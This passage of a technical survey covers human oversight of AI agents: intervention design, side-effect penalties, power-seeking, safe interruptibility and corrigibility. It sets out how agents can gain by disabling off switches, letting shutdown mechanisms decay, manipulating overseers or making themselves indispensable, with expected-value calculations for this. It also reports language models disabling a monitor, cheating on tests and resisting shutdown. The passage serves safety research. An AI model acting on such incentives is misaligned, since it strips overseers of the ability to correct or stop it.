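Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. In Anthropic's August 2026 figures, Claude Code users approved 97 percent of these requests but rejected 39 percent of plans. A high approval rate is reasonable if most commands are safe, so these numbers don't prove that people read plans more carefully. A plan also arrives before the agent starts work, when more alternatives are usually still open. A purchasing system could show the reviewer a plan with all three offers and their expiry times before it orders anything.

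### Temporary intervention

A person who spots a problem may hesitate to stop the whole system. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes another option, in which the person changes the system's behaviour for a limited time or a single case, after which it returns to normal. Herrmann calls a system *intervenable* if its interface supports such changes, including ways to prepare, end and reverse them.

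His example is a truck's automatic brake assistant, which may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers switch it off there and occasionally forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended it for a fixed time and signalled when it was active again would avoid this danger.

Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels according to the mental effort they require. The purchasing case could include all six:

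| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses or rejects a decision until later | Hold the order with A for 15 minutes |
| 2 | Changes the current decision directly | Replace A with B |
| 3 | Changes data or rules for the current case | Add 500 euros to A's price for late deliveries, which puts B first |
| 4 | Tries a change to see what happens | Test several penalties for late deliveries |
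| 5 | Changes how the system handles certain future cases | Apply the penalty to similar orders this month |
| 6 | Changes several cases that affect one another | Hold three orders that share a budget |

Higher levels of intervention require more planning and generally take longer, so a short window limits which ones the reviewer can use. With five minutes left before the horizon, the reviewer could replace A with B but probably couldn't test a new pricing rule. A pause is the easiest intervention, but B's offer can still expire during it.

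Some interventions are safe only if a fallback exists. In another of Herrmann's examples, an AI system warns a plant operator to replace a pump. To test whether the prediction is right, she ignores the warning but keeps a spare pump ready. Without the spare, the test could shut down the plant.

The automatic return to normal can also cause problems. If the reviewer pauses the order with A and is then called away, the system may place the order when the pause ends. Herrmann therefore requires the interface to show everyone affected by an intervention when it begins and ends. He also recommends recording each intervention and its reason. If reviewers keep adding a penalty for A's late deliveries, the company should change the ranking permanently.

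Employees must also feel able to intervene. Herrmann notes that many will reject an AI system's decision only if their organisation supports them. A reviewer who expects criticism for paying 400 euros more may spend her remaining minutes looking for a justification.

Herrmann derived the six levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and carry out actions, but hasn't tested them experimentally. He found individual features that allow temporary intervention, such as the party mode on a heating system, but no complete interface designed for it. So nobody has shown that such an interface would help people recover alternatives more often.

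### Interrupting a model while it reasons

An intervention may also fail because the AI system doesn't use the new information properly. Suppose a purchasing agent is still comparing suppliers when the reviewer tells it about supplier A's late deliveries. The agent has to take the message into account without losing track of the rest of the task.

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tested whether models that write out their reasoning can handle interruptions. When new information arrived late in the reasoning, performance fell by up to 60 percent. Some models seemed to doubt the update. Others abandoned their reasoning under time pressure and gave wrong answers. Some that had to answer immediately continued reasoning inside the answer. Newer models may handle interruptions better.

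Restarting the agent with all the information could avoid these problems if there is enough time. But if the agent needs ten minutes to compare the suppliers and B's horizon is six minutes away, the reviewer would do better to place the order herself.

### Deciding before the window opens

People can also do some of the oversight in advance. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that reacting to an agent's individual actions becomes impractical as the agent takes on longer tasks. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. Checking every email would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but checking only the overall pattern would reveal some mistakes too late.

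Baum and colleagues propose that, before the agent starts, a person set its rules, its priorities and the conditions for asking a human. Afterwards, she reviews what happened and improves the rules for next time. They see this as an addition to intervention, because the agent still hands over to a person when one of the conditions applies.

The purchasing reviewer could set two rules in the morning:

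- If the cheapest supplier delivered late on its last two orders, choose the next cheapest, provided that it costs no more than 5 percent extra.
- If no supplier meets the rules, call the reviewer or her deputy at least an hour before the next offer expires.

B costs 4 percent more than A, so the system would order from B at 16:00 while the reviewer was in her meeting. She would have understood the choice and made it hours earlier, when she had no deadline.

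The proposal is philosophical, and Baum and colleagues don't test it. It also works only for problems that someone has foreseen. If A had a good delivery record but had just announced a strike, neither rule would apply, and the company would still need someone who could notice the news and act before 16:40.

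## Objectives that penalise closing off options

Rules written in advance protect only the options someone thought to mention. Some researchers have instead changed an agent's objective so that it loses reward for closing off options of any kind. Most of this work concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. If the reward covers only the task, the agent has no incentive to preserve anything else. For example, a robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly will break a vase in its shortest path.

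### Counting what drops out of reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward:

> total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the present state of the world, and s′ is the *baseline* state it is compared with. The function d measures how far the present state falls short of the baseline, and β sets how heavily that shortfall is penalised. A penalty is more flexible than a ban on irreversible actions, which would stop a robot from making an omelette because that requires breaking eggs.

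The simplest d measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after the first irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* looks at every state the agent might want to reach:

> d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

In the basic version, R(s; x) is the agent's maximum probability of reaching x from s. A discounted version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.

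A robot is in cell 1 of a four-cell corridor, and a box is in cell 2. The robot can push the box but can't pull it or climb over it, so the robot always stays to the left of the box. There are six such arrangements, and the robot can reach all of them from the starting one.

| Action | Arrangements still reachable | Can the robot restore the start? | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
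| No push | 6 | Yes | 0 |
| Push the box to cell 3 | 5 | No | 1/6 |
| Push the box to cell 4 | 3 | No | 3/6 |

If the robot has to stand in cell 2 to do its job, it can't avoid the first push, but the second is unnecessary. A penalty for irreversibility is the same after one push or two, while relative reachability gives the robot a reason to stop at one. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference in a *gridworld*, a small board of squares on which an agent moves. Agents with the simpler penalty pushed a box into a corner for good, while agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer path and left it movable.

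In the purchasing case, sending an early notice to the losing bidders could make "buy from B" unavailable. The system would lose reward for sending the notice even if no rule mentioned notices, provided its world model included how bidders respond to them.

### Keeping other goals attainable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the fact that designers often specify the wrong reward and correct it later. The correction comes too late if the agent has already broken the equipment it needs. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions. For each one, the agent estimates the most it could still collect after an action a, written Qᵢ(s, a), and after doing nothing, written Qᵢ(s, ∅):

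> penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|
>
> adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose there are two extra functions, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. An action changes these values to 6 and 11, so the penalty is 4 + 1 = 5, which becomes 0.25 when divided by 20. With λ at 0.67, a task reward of 1 falls to about 0.83.

The extra functions can be random, because a broken machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers intended. In one gridworld, five random functions were enough to prevent the side effect.

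The penalty covers gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue goals, to discourage it from disabling its off switch. An agent that disables its switch can pursue almost any goal better than one that someone has turned off. A penalty on losses alone does not apply to this gain, and in the experiment, the agent given that penalty disabled its switch.

The simplest version of the full method failed this test too. Qᵢ is calculated as if the agent will act as well as possible from the next step on, which includes disabling the switch one step later, so disabling it now changes Qᵢ only slightly. With the experiment's settings and an extra function that gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, the penalty is 1. It would be 250 if the comparison were with actual shutdown. The version that passed used a model to simulate several steps of doing nothing after each action.

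### Choosing the baseline

Both methods need a baseline, and each common choice can lead the agent to do something its designers don't want.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | It blocks changes made by others |
| Inaction | The world if it had never acted | It undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if it had skipped its latest action | It leaves delayed damage unrepaired |

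Krakovna and colleagues use a conveyor belt that carries sushi towards a hungry person to demonstrate the first problem. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. Agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility with the starting state as the baseline took the sushi off the belt.

In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so under the inaction baseline, the vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Several agents with this baseline collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

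The stepwise baseline penalises each action only once, which removes the reason to put the vase back. But if an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whatever the agent does next. A broken vase is then the default, so the stepwise baseline does not penalise the breakage. Designers can catch this by simulating the future after each action, but *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where this still fails. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase inside if the door stays open. The agent receives the penalty when it opens the door. The broken vase then becomes the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

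Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline for penalties. A car on a winding road would crash if the driving system did nothing, so spilling coffee inside the car adds no penalty when the outcome is compared with a crash.

The two inaction baselines also fail to penalise the purchasing system for letting supplier B's offer lapse, because the offer expires at 17:00 whether or not the system acts. A starting-state baseline would penalise this loss, but it would also give the system a reason to stop another customer from buying B's last parts.

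### Leaving room for the next task

The 2020 paper replaces the penalty with a bonus for being able to carry out whatever task comes next in the same surroundings. Apart from a scaling factor, the bonus in state s is

> Σ F(i) × E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it, and γ is slightly below 1, so quicker completion is worth more. Reversibility is the special case in which the only possible next task is to restore the starting state.

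By itself, this bonus makes the agent take the sushi, since some future task might involve it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent that did nothing during the current task and has reached state s′. A future task counts as complete only when both agents have finished it:

> Σ F(i) × E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

With γ at 0.9, a task that takes the agent two steps and the reference agent four is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The agent gains nothing by cutting its own time to one step. If the reference agent could never complete the task because someone has eaten the sushi, the task is worth nothing, so the agent has no incentive to take the dish. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in a world without chance events, doing nothing earns the highest possible bonus. The agent then has no reason to interfere except to complete its task.

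They tested the bonus in five gridworlds. The last two are puzzles in which the agent collects coins and may trap boxes against walls on the way.

| Agent | Interference with sushi | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
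| Future tasks, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, approximated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Except in the sushi column, the numbers are average side effects per attempt. The exact method ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. The neural network could handle that puzzle but still caused about one side effect per attempt.

The reference agent does nothing from the start, so its vase stays intact, which gives the actual agent a reason to close the open door of the house. But in a world without chance events, the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline, which led some agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Returning to the default is useful when it prevents or repairs damage the agent caused, but harmful when it undoes a change that was the purpose of the task, such as rescuing the vase.

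### Later work on side effects

These methods date from 2018 to 2020, and later researchers have used them differently. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to large, randomly generated worlds in which patterns grow and die by fixed rules. A single random reward function was enough for the agent to complete its task and avoid many side effects.

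Planning researchers have used the idea of future tasks more directly. In an example from *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot has to move a block out of the way. A planner that considers only the current task puts the block in the blue region, which is needed for the next task, and then has to move it again. A planner that estimates the effort of likely future tasks puts it in the white region instead, although this takes slightly more effort at first.

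Designers used to fix the weight λ in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts it while the agent runs, using conformal methods like those that produce answer sets with a chosen error rate. This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The method also works with any scoring function in place of the Q-values. Aran Nayebi has included an attainable-utility term in a design for corrigible agents.

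### Learning from the order of events

An agent can also learn which actions it can undo. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* notes that this normally takes a working knowledge of physics, which learning agents usually lack. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) estimates reversibility from the order in which events happen. A photograph of a whole vase was obviously taken before one of the same vase broken, but photographs of a door open and closed could have been taken in either order.

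1. The agent acts and records what it observes.
2. A program picks two observations from the same short stretch of time and hides their order.
3. A neural network guesses which came first, then learns from the right answer.
4. To judge an action, the network compares the situations before and after it. If the network is almost certain of the order, the action is probably irreversible.

Nobody has to label actions as safe or dangerous. Suppose the recordings contain 100 pairs that show the door once open and once closed, and the open door came first in 52. In 100 similar pairs that show the vase once intact and once broken, the intact vase came first every time. If the designer sets the threshold at 80 percent, the agent may use the door but should leave the vase alone.

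The estimate can reduce the agent's reward for irreversible actions during exploration, or it can filter out those actions and make the agent choose again. The filter resembles a shield but has no proof of safety. The paper tested both methods in several environments, including Sokoban, a puzzle in which one badly placed box can make a level unsolvable. In simpler artificial tasks, agents learned policies that never failed and caused no side effects, even without access to the task reward.

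The sequence of events is only indirect evidence of reversibility. If nobody in the recordings ever cancels an order, placing one looks irreversible even though A cancels for free. A clock in the picture would reveal the sequence of every pair and make everything look irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) also notes that a short time window misses slow ways of reversing an action, and that one threshold rarely suits every situation. It replaces the network's guess with a running estimate of reversibility over a chosen number of steps, and adds a rollback. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains an agent to recognise states it can't get out of and to use this to decide when to ask a person for help.

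### Whose options the agent preserves

All these objectives measure what the agent can reach. Suppose a robot locks a storeroom and keeps the key. The staff can no longer get in, but relative reachability without discounting measures no loss because the robot can still enter.

An agent can have reason to protect its own options even without such an objective. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power in a state as the reward it could collect from there on, averaged over many possible goals:

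> POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most the agent can collect starting from s, and the formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

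Turner and colleagues' main result rests on symmetry. Suppose shutdown leads to one final outcome, staying on gives a choice of two others, and the agent is rewarded only for the final outcome. The rewards 9, 5 and 2 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in two of them, so staying on is best in the other four. They prove that the same tendency holds whenever the options available after one choice include a copy of those available after the other, which is common in environments where someone can shut the agent down.

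Turner and colleagues' theorem describes what is optimal for most reward functions, but designers don't choose reward functions at random. They could choose one that rewards the system for being switched off, which would make shutdown optimal. The theorem also covers only perfectly optimal behaviour, and Turner and colleagues left extending it to trained systems for later work.

POWER takes the best result available under each possible goal and averages these results, much as Kreps's formula values a menu by the best option it offers under each possible future taste. The same kind of calculation can help an overseer if it uses her goals and her actual ability to achieve them instead of the agent's.

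### Measuring human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective of this kind. The robot doesn't try to find out what people want. It considers a wide range of goals they might have and estimates C, the probability that a person would attain each one, with less credit for goals that take longer. The estimate relies on a model of how people behave, including their mistakes and what they know about the robot. A person's power, in bits, is

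> I = log₂ Σ C² over all possible goals

Suppose the reviewer's possible goals are to buy from A, B or C, and delay doesn't matter. If she could get any of them for certain, her power would be log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If she has only a 30 percent chance of getting back in time for B, B adds 0.09 instead of 1 to the sum inside the logarithm, and her power falls to 1.06 bits. Relative reachability would still count B as fully available if the purchasing system could order from it.

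Squaring C rewards reliability. Two goals that a person can attain for certain give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50 percent chance each give 0 bits.

Heitzig and Potham then combine the power of everyone affected:

> P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI) over all people

The number ξ sets how strongly the formula favours equality. With ξ at 1, two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1, while 3 bits for one and 1 bit for the other give only 0.68. If two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one makes up for the other losing their only bit. Similar formulas combine P over time and over uncertain futures, favouring steady, predictable power. The robot usually picks actions that score well, but not always the highest-scoring one, in case the measure leaves out something important.

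Heitzig and Potham derive these formulas from explicit axioms, one of which is that it makes no difference who holds the power. The formulas therefore don't account for an overseer's special right to decide, and a company would have to add it. The result also depends on the list of goals. Listing many near-identical versions of one goal inflates a person's measured power, just as counting ten resellers of the same parts separately inflates a count of suppliers.

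The only experiment so far is small. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a robot that shared a gridworld with a simulated person behind a locked door. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted to reach, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

### Commitments that give people more options

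Suppose a robot has two unlabelled buttons. One makes it fetch a hammer and the other a saw, and the person can press only once. Whichever tool she wants, she has a 50 percent chance of getting it, so her power is log₂(0.25 + 0.25), or −1 bit. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, it has fewer choices than before, but the person can now get the tool she wants, and her power rises to 1 bit.

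In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that a robot that fully maximises human power and can bind itself at the start does at least as well, and usually better, by committing to the policy it would have followed anyway. The robot behaves the same either way, so any plan the person could have made without the commitment still works. Knowing what the robot will do, she may also find a better plan. The proof assumes a single, perfectly rational person who thinks the robot might do anything it hasn't ruled out, and whose goals don't depend on whether it commits.

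An early commitment doesn't always reduce the overseer's options. An order with a 3,000-euro cancellation fee closes off B, but if the system makes a binding promise to send no notices before 17:00 and to place whichever order the reviewer chooses, it limits only itself. The theorem concerns a commitment to a complete policy, which specifies a response to every situation. Heitzig and Potham accept that a robot usually can't explain such a policy in full, and a shorter promise might not cover what happens if A's staff go on strike.

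The objective also gives the robot a reason to check an order before it obeys. In one model, a person gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time and values a result 1 percent less for each step of delay. Her chance of getting what she wants, adjusted for delay, is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once. If it asks twice, the figure is slightly lower but still rounds to 0.96. The robot therefore asks once, although the 2025 paper had stated that it would ask twice.

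#### Reported side effects

Heitzig and Potham also predict some unwelcome behaviour from theory, though they haven't observed it in experiments. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that made them cooperate better. Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra penalty for this. The robot might also gain more power than the people it helps, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand.

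The robot would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would normally keep a pause button working, but not if people depended heavily on the robot and paused it often. In one calculation, where a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, the robot disables the pause button if it expects her to press it more than about 9 percent of the time. An overseer who often needs to pause the robot is therefore most likely to lose the button.

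## Interruptible and corrigible agents

An agent built to protect people's options can still have a reason to stop them from pausing it, as Heitzig and Potham's calculation about the pause button illustrates. Researchers working on interruptible and corrigible agents try to remove such reasons. Most of this work is about protecting people's ability to stop an agent or change its goal, and only some of it deals with what people can still choose afterwards.

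### Learning from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward for the trip. The average reward for going outside falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would prefer it to go out. In a worse case, a robot might learn to disable the button that shuts it down.

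An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually chooses as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. This must hold for any rule that decides when to interrupt the agent and any behaviour the interruption imposes on it.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's own choice, so the task itself doesn't change. Whether the agent is then safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate how much each action is worth. After an action that earns r, they move the estimate towards

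> Q-learning: r + γ × value of the best next action
>
> Sarsa: r + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Suppose a robot can either sort boxes inside, which is worth 0.6, or step outside, which earns 0 but lets it carry a box, worth 1. Once it is outside, interruptions force it to stand still half the time, which is worth 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, Q-learning values stepping outside at 0.9, because it uses the value of the best next action, carrying a box, even when the robot is interrupted. Sarsa averages over the actions actually taken and values stepping outside at 0.45. The Q-learning robot therefore goes out and the Sarsa robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong remove this effect of interruptions with a small change to Sarsa, which then learns from an action the agent would have chosen itself instead of the one the interruption imposed.

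The proofs require the agent to sometimes ignore the button early in training, because an agent that always obeys it in some situation may never learn what to do there. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the agent ignores about 14 percent of presses after 1,000 steps and 7 percent after a million. Under a faster schedule, based on visits to each situation, it ignores about 3 percent after 1,000 visits.

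The proofs for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa also assume that the agent can reach any state from any other. The purchasing case breaks this assumption, because no action leads from 17:30 back to B's open offer. Orseau and Armstrong have a weaker result for an idealised agent in worlds where mistakes can be permanent. But it compares the agent with a perfect one that starts from the same situation, so the comparison ignores options that are already gone.

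Safe interruptibility also does not ensure that the agent is in a safe state when someone interrupts it. For a robot that might be interrupted halfway down the stairs with a heavy box, the designers can choose an imposed behaviour that puts the box down gently, but one that drops it would also satisfy the definition. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare for an interruption, even one it knows about, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. Orseau and Armstrong leave to future work an agent that does prepare, and they say this may need a completely different solution.

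### Planning as if nobody will step in

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask for more than an agent that doesn't learn to avoid interruptions. A corrigible agent in their sense meets at least four conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
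- It preserves their ability to correct it, and any new agents it creates are corrigible too.

One method they examine is *utility indifference*. The agent has a normal goal, which gives a score N, and a shutdown goal, which gives a score S and applies once someone presses the button. A compensation payment makes the two cases equally good for the agent:

> score after a press = S + (expected N without a press − expected S with a press)

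The agent then gains nothing by preventing or causing the press. Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds the aim that the agent should want to preserve the switch. The basic method doesn't achieve this. Suppose the purchasing agent can earn 10, and maintaining its shutdown mechanism reduces that by 1. A press that fails to stop the agent scores −50 under the shutdown goal.

| Choice | Score without a press | Score with a press, before compensation | Score with a press, after compensation |
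|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain the mechanism | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Let it decay | 10 | −50 | 10 |

The agent does better by letting the shutdown mechanism decay, because the compensation then rises from 9 to 60, which covers the entire loss from the failed shutdown. For the same reason, the agent may hand work to another agent that has no off switch.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* emphasises that the results in the 2015 paper follow directly from maximising expected utility and don't depend on anything peculiar to shutdown. The problem therefore also applies to preserving alternatives. If the maintenance cost is replaced with a fee for extending B's offer, an indifferent agent won't pay it, because B is useful only if the reviewer rejects A, and the agent plans as if she won't.

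Jessica Taylor's *causal indifference* (2016) corrects part of this. The agent adds its score if the human asks for shutdown to its score if she doesn't, and ignores its own influence on which one happens. Maintaining the mechanism now scores 9 + 0 = 9, while letting it decay scores 10 − 50 = −40, so the agent maintains it. A designer could protect B in the same way by giving the shutdown goal 5 points if B is still available when the agent stops, which would make the extension worth its fee of 1.

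Neither method guarantees that the human will ask for shutdown when she should. In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt construct a case in which both kinds of agent obey every instruction but first manipulate the human, so she sometimes fails to ask for shutdown. Her average outcome is −1/4, where 0 is neutral.

#### Accepting a new goal

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to convert almost any goal into one that gives the agent no reason to resist changes. In the paper's example, an agent must reach a target by crossing a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. An agent forbidden to refuse requests presses the button first, while an agent rewarded for shutting down triggers requests on purpose.

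The transformation has two steps. The agent first gains the ability to refuse a request without penalty, which makes a detour to the button pointless. Its new goal then scores each plan as if the agent were going to refuse, and adds a small bonus if the agent actually accepts. Suppose reaching the target directly is worth 10, the detour subtracts 1, a request comes half the time, and the bonus is 0.1.

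| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent chooses each action for its immediate score, so it has no reason to protect its goal for later. Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible as long as the original goal places no value on its own survival. Until a request arrives, the agent performs as well as it would have with the original goal. It also lets people override an action partway through. An agent might still block requests if there were no penalty for doing so, so the designer has to make sure there always is one.

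Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt. The models had to pass programming tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time with the ordinary goal and 1 percent of the time with the transformed goal. But they still cheated in 92 percent of cases, because the transformation changes how an agent responds to correction, not how it approaches the task.

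Hudson accepts that an agent may do significant damage before anyone asks it to change, and suggests adding incentives for caution, such as attainable utility preservation. The transformation would keep such an incentive because it keeps whatever the original goal rewards. But the agent still scores its plans as if it will refuse every request, so it gives no weight to the chance that a person will step in and want B. The goal would therefore have to reward B's availability for its own sake.

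### Stopping has to be harmless

Carey and Everitt deal most directly with what remains after a shutdown. Their model has four steps. The agent acts, the human decides whether to ask for shutdown, the agent responds, and the human gets a result worth U, where 0 is neutral. The human can follow any policy, so unlike the off-switch game, the model doesn't require her to be rational. An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

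- **Obedience:** it would shut down whenever the human asked, even in situations where she doesn't actually ask. Any agents it has created must shut down too.
- **Vigilance:** its behaviour ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she would expect a better result from stopping than from continuing.
- **Caution:** shutting it down would give an average result of at least 0.

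Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent never leaves the human with an average result below 0. If continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and gets the result of stopping. Otherwise, she may let the agent continue, which she expects to be at least as good. Her average result is therefore never worse than if the agent stopped every time, and caution means that stopping every time gives an average of at least 0.

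Without caution, the first two conditions guarantee only that she does no worse than she would by stopping the agent. Suppose the purchasing agent has ordered from A, whose late delivery will cost the company 30. If B is still available, stopping the order and buying from B is worth 5. If every other supplier is unavailable, stopping the order halts production and costs 50.

| Situation | Stop | Continue | What a vigilant reviewer does | Result |
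|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is still available | 5 | −30 | Stops the agent | 5 |
| No other supplier remains | −50 | −30 | Lets it continue | −30 |

The agent is obedient in both situations. In the second, the reviewer has a working stop button and rightly decides not to press it. Carey and Everitt call this a loophole because an agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Caution, a condition about recoverability, closes the loophole by requiring that an acceptable outcome still be available after the agent stops.

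Caution is a weaker condition than the recoverability of a particular alternative. If the agent has lost B but C remains and the company can accept C's price, the agent is still cautious. In viability theory terms, caution is closer to staying in the viability kernel than to staying in the capture basin of B. Caution also depends on the average value of stopping. If stopping is worth 10 in nine cases out of ten and −80 in the tenth, the average is 1 and the agent counts as cautious, but a reviewer who faces the tenth case can't stop it safely.

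Vigilance has a similar gap because it depends only on what the reviewer knows. If her screen shows only the order with A, she can be perfectly vigilant without learning about B.

#### Non-obstruction

Alex Turner suggested in 2020 that people want corrigible agents because such agents don't get in the way if people turn out to want something else. Based on this idea, Carey and Everitt call an agent *non-obstructive* over a range of possible changes in what the human wants and how she behaves if, after each change, she does at least as well as she would by having the agent shut down.

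A chatbot can serve its user's original wishes well and still be obstructive. In one example, it manipulates the user's instruction and then does the opposite of what the user says, so the conversation still ends when ending it is best. The chatbot is obstructive because, if the user comes to want only to be obeyed, the result is −1, compared with 0 for shutting it down.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive for every change that leaves the human vigilant. The result does not involve caution. The test for non-obstruction compares the agent's outcome with the outcome of shutdown, so the agent with no other supplier in the table above passes, because −30 is better than −50. An agent that uses up the alternatives makes shutdown worse, which makes the test easier to pass.

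#### Building a cautious agent

An algorithm that maximises a task reward subject to all three conditions would produce a shutdown instructable agent, if one is possible. But checking vigilance and caution exactly requires the human's true values, and a designer who had those could tell the agent to pursue them directly. Carey and Everitt therefore look for approximations. For caution, they suggest attainable utility preservation and the future-task bonus, so side-effect methods could provide the caution that obedience alone does not ensure. Those methods also raise the problem of choosing a baseline.

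The designer also has to decide what shutdown means. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. Carey and Everitt say an agent should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. For the purchasing agent, that might mean giving the reviewer a list of open offers and their deadlines when it stops.

### When an agent has reason to manage its overseers

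Clark argues that agents that see no benefit in human correction have an incentive to make themselves indispensable, though an agent might also do so by accident. If there is a 10 percent chance that people will overrule such an agent, and being overruled would lower its result by 50, their power to overrule it lowers its expected result by 5. The agent can accept this loss, become indispensable, influence the people in charge, or remove their power altogether.

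Clark calculates what each response would gain compared with accepting the loss:

> gain = q × recovered loss − cost − p × (loss from a provoked override − present expected loss)

Here q is the chance that the response works, and p is the chance that it provokes people to overrule the agent. Suppose the agent loses 0.5 by trying to influence its overseers, and half the time this recovers 4 of the 5 it loses under oversight. If it provokes an override, it loses 60, which is 55 more than if it had accepted the oversight. If p is 2 percent, the gain is 2 − 0.5 − 1.1 = 0.4. If p is 10 percent, it is 2 − 0.5 − 5.5 = −4, and the agent does better to accept the oversight. Making influence easier to detect raises p, which can remove the incentive to try it. Preserving other suppliers helps in a similar way, because it is harder for an agent to become indispensable when the company can switch to another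 supplier.

An agent whose goal is to promote human welfare may still manipulate the people who can overrule it. Clark assumes that about 20,000 people in laboratories and regulators could overrule advanced AI, out of a world population of 8.1 billion. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare, harm to those 20,000 can reduce the total by at most about 2.5 millionths. Manipulating them would then be worthwhile for an agent that expected it to raise total welfare by more than that. The harm would be larger if the goal also counted losing control over AI as bad for everyone it governs.

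The best reply is that an agent that is sure of its goal can have reason to value correction, like the uncertain robot in the off-switch game, if it knows that it makes mistakes. If human overrides lose the agent 5 units of value but prevent errors that would lose it 6 on average, the agent is better off by 1 and should want to keep them. Clark accepts this. In experiments, some language models have resisted shutdown or retraining, but Clark notes that related behaviour seems to depend more on how developers train a model than on how capable it is.

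An agent that values correction only for catching its mistakes may value correction less as the agent improves. It also has no reason to protect an alternative that a person might want for some other purpose.

### Changing how the agent ranks outcomes

#### No preference about how long it runs

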